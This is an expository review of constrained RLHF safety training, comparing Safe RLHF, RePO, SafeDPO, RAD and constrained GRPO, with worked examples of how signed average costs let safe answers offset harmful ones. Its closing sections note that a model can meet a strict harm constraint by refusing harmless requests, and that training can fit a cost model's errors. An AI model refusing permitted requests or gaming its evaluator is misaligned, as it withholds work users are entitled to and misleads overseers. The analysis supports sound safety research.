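Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. Annotators compare pairs of answers, a separate network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to raise the predicted reward. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had annotators rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and label each answer as safe or unsafe. The researchers trained a reward model R on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model C on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels. C gives positive scores to answers it classes as harmful and negative scores to the rest.

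The researchers started from a strict problem:

maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt x and every answer y

Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that this constraint holds for every possible answer, so they replaced it with E[C] ≤ −d, averaged over prompts and answers, where d is a safety margin rather than a budget. A Lagrange multiplier, updated from a moving average of the cost, sets the weight of the penalty.

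Human annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers harmful before this training and 2.45% after three rounds of it. The later rounds also added new annotations and prompts from researchers who had attacked the model, so the reduction cannot be attributed to the constraint alone. In a separate test, the adaptive multiplier gave a better balance of helpfulness and harmlessness than any of seven fixed weights.

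### Offsetting with signed costs

Suppose a model answers four prompts as follows:

| Prompt | Cost | Positive part of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 0 |
| 2 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | +4 | 4 |
| Total | −2 | 4 |
| Mean | −0.5 | 1 |

The mean cost is below zero, so the model meets an average limit of zero despite its harmful answer to the fourth prompt.

In the robot tasks, an episode without cost leaves 25 units of budget unused, so it can offset at most 25 units of excess cost in other episodes. Signed costs have no such limit unless the cost model has a lowest possible score. For example, if 99% of answers cost +1 and 1% cost −99, the mean is zero. Markov's inequality, which limits how often large costs can occur when costs are never negative, does not apply.

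If every answer has a cost of at least −20, the inequality applies to C + 20, but the bound is weak. If the mean cost is at most zero, up to 80% of answers can still have a cost of 5 or more. Even with a mean of −10, almost half of all answers can be harmful. Dai and colleagues introduced d to control the probability of harmful answers, but limiting the mean of signed costs controls that probability only loosely.

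Signed costs also affect what the model learns. For a given multiplier, lowering a safe answer's cost from −3 to −4 improves the training objective as much as lowering a harmful answer's cost from +4 to +3. Training can therefore make safe answers more guarded than they need to be while some answers remain harmful.

### Rectified Policy Optimization

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this offsetting "safety compensation". Their method, RePO, which they presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, penalises only the positive part of each answer's cost:

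maximise E[R] − λ × E[max(C, 0)]

Another term keeps the model close to its starting point. The mean of max(C, 0) is zero only if the model never gives an answer with a positive cost. Rectifying the cost therefore gives a zero-budget problem, where the average and per-episode constraints are equivalent.

In each update, RePO samples answers to a batch of prompts and sorts them into safe and unsafe. Safe answers contribute only their reward objective. For unsafe answers, RePO subtracts λ times the cost objective from the reward objective, then divides the result by 1 + λ to keep the two groups on a similar scale. It then raises λ in proportion to the batch mean of the positive costs.

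With a step size of 0.1, the four answers in the table would raise RePO's λ by 0.1 but lower an ordinary multiplier by 0.05. Because RePO's λ can never fall, Peng and colleagues cap it at 15 for one model and 80 for another. With a finite λ, a high enough reward can still outweigh the penalty for a harmful answer, as with the finite penalty in Sauté RL.

### What RePO changed in practice

Peng and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B and Llama 3.2-3B on prompts from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, using the reward and cost models that Dai and colleagues released. They compared RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, which learns from preference pairs for one objective and then the other. In the table, the change in helpfulness is relative to the starting model.

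| Model | Method | Change in helpfulness | Mean cost | Safe answers (cost model) | Safe answers (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Starting model | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Starting model | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
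| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

Safe RLHF brought Llama's mean cost almost 7 units below the limit, but 23% of the answers were still harmful according to the cost model used in training. RePO reduced that share to under 9%.

Training and evaluation used the same cost model, which favours methods that fit its errors. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, provides a more independent check. It ranked RePO and Safe RLHF in the same order, but classed more than a quarter of RePO's answers as unsafe. Most of the prompts in the GPT-4o evaluation came from other datasets, so the two columns differ in both judge and prompts.

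Peng and colleagues treat the comparison with Safe RLHF as a test of the rectified penalty, but the models differed in other ways too. For Alpaca, the Safe RLHF baseline was a model that Dai and colleagues had released. For Llama, Peng and colleagues trained both versions themselves, but RePO's learning rate was two and a half times Safe RLHF's.

Another experiment showed offsetting more directly. It used prompts on which Alpaca's average cost was already below zero, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Training with the average constraint did not improve safety further, while RePO reduced the number of unsafe answers. In the training logs, about a third of the answers in each 128-answer batch were still unsafe at the end with Safe RLHF, compared with only a few with RePO.

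### What a per-prompt constraint leaves out

A limit on the expected cost of each prompt would prevent offsetting between prompts, but not between answers to the same prompt. If a model's answer to one prompt has a cost of −1 nine times out of ten and +4 otherwise, the expected cost is −0.5. RePO is stricter because it rectifies the cost of each sampled answer before averaging, which gives this prompt a mean penalty of 0.4.

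RePO still learns only from answers it samples, so, like other batch-based methods, it can miss rare harmful ones. Language models also normally give every sequence of words a nonzero probability, so they cannot meet the strict constraint exactly if any harmful answer exists. The constraint does not cover prompts outside the training data, including attacks written later.

In *SafeDPO*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) return to the strict constraint without sampling new answers. They prove that the ideal policy gives harmful answers zero probability and reweights the starting model's safe answers by exp(R/β), where β controls how close the policy stays to that model. The proof assumes that the starting model's probability of answering safely is above some minimum for every prompt.

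SafeDPO approaches this policy by editing the preference data. If annotators preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, it reverses the preference. If both answers are unsafe, it discards the pair, so a prompt with only unsafe answers in the data provides no training signal. The theorem describes the ideal policy, not the one that a network learns from a finite number of pairs.

*On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time (2025)* applies the idea behind Sauté RL while the model generates its answer. A small critic uses the remaining safety budget to guide generation. By contrast, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints (2025)* provides a probabilistic guarantee only for the expected cost.

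### Constraining the tail instead of the average

The best-controlled comparison is in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, by Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-3B with Safe RLHF and with several versions of their method, RAD, using the same reward and cost models and three random seeds. RAD constrains the distribution of costs over all prompts, so the comparison tests a limit on the tail of that distribution rather than on each prompt.

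Let q(u) be the cost that a share u of answers does not exceed, and q_ref(u) the same quantity for the starting model. RAD requires

∫ w(u) × max(0, q_ref(u) − q(u)) du ≥ 10, with u running from 0 to 1.

The weights w(u) determine how much each part of the cost distribution counts. Equal weights treat all costs alike, while CVaR weights count only the highest. The starting model's mean cost was about zero, so the researchers gave Safe RLHF a comparable limit of −10.

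With equal weights, RAD's constraint is weaker than a limit on the mean, because it adds up improvements and leaves out deteriorations. Suppose every answer from the starting model has a cost of 0, and after training half the answers have a cost of −20 and half have a cost of +30. The integral is 10, so the policy satisfies the constraint, although its mean cost has risen to 5. It would fail with CVaR weights on the worst half.

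The results fit this analysis. The cost model classified 93% of Safe RLHF's answers as safe, compared with 92% for RAD with equal weights and 97% for RAD with CVaR weights. The CVaR version had a higher mean cost than Safe RLHF but a lower tail cost, and it scored lower on helpfulness. Three versions that increased the weights more gradually reached 96% safe answers with about the same helpfulness as Safe RLHF.

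The advantage was smaller on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training. GPT-4o-mini judged the CVaR version's answer less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 28.6% of comparisons and more harmful in 24.9%, a difference well within the variation between seeds. One of the gradual versions had a clearer lead, 30.4% to 20.7%.

### Constraints on groups of answers

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to each prompt and needs no critic. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Averaging the costs of a group's answers could therefore estimate the average cost for that prompt, but the main constrained versions of GRPO still set their multipliers from averages over the whole batch.

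Dividing by the standard deviation can cancel the multiplier. Suppose two answers have the same reward and costs of 0 and 1. After the penalty, their scores differ by λ, but normalizing them gives +1 and −1 for any positive λ. *Safety as a Budget (2026)* reports this failure in models that process text and images. The harm multiplier rose to between 3.2 and 4.7, but harm did not fall. It was 10.2% on new prompts, compared with 8.9% for ordinary GRPO.

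Girgis and de Schaetzen (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show that combining reward and costs before the division also makes each multiplier change the weight of every other objective. They found that a different way of combining them satisfied the constraints more reliably in a gridworld, a driving benchmark and a mathematical task. *SafeDojo* (2026), for robot control, and *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), for clinical agents, standardise reward and cost separately before weighting them. Both still adjust the multiplier according to average violations, and *GPAgentBench-2K* explicitly states that it gives no hard guarantee.

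Group comparisons have a further weakness on the most dangerous prompts. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment (2026)* found that half of all groups of eight answers were entirely unsafe. If every answer in a group receives the same safety score, none scores above the group's average, so the group provides no safety signal. A separate constraint for each prompt would not solve this without another source of information, such as a safe reference answer.

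### The case for averages

Average constraints are easier to optimise. The usual theory of Lagrange multipliers assumes that some policy keeps the cost strictly below its limit, which is impossible when the mean of a non-negative cost must be zero. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) rejects per-answer enforcement, expecting it to make optimisation "brittle". It instead penalises max(0, E[C] − d), which rectifies the cost after averaging. In the four-prompt example with a limit of zero, this penalty would be zero, whereas RePO's total is 4.

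However, Pandit and colleagues use costs between 0 and 1, so safe answers can do much less to offset harmful ones. If the mean cost is at most 0.1, then by Markov's inequality at most 20% of answers can have a cost of 0.5 or more. Human evaluators found the resulting model less harmful than Safe RLHF in 677 comparisons and more harmful in 455, but the researchers had changed both the cost model and the penalty.

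Averages are also less sensitive to errors in the cost model. A combined cost model that Dai and colleagues trained for evaluation classified about 86% of test answers correctly. A per-answer constraint penalizes each harmless answer misclassified as harmful, whereas errors in opposite directions can partly cancel in an average.

Pandit and colleagues found a much larger problem in a sample of 1,000 answers from a Safe RLHF model. Safe RLHF's cost model rated only 94 as safe, although experts confirmed that at least 714 were. This contrasts sharply with the 91% that Peng and colleagues measured for Alpaca, so the choice of prompts or the way scores were converted into labels may explain much of the gap. Either way, how well a strict constraint works depends on the accuracy of the classifier that enforces it.

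The strongest practical argument for average limits is that they let a developer set separate budgets for harm and refusal, as *Safety as a Budget* does, and accept a small rate of each. A model can satisfy any per-answer harm constraint by refusing every doubtful request, including harmless ones. But a limit on the average does not necessarily make a model more helpful. With signed costs, it can reward extra caution in answers that are already safe, and in Peng and colleagues' experiments helpfulness fell under Safe RLHF and rose under RePO. Those helpfulness scores do not count refusals of harmless requests, so they do not show how much a per-answer constraint increases such refusals.
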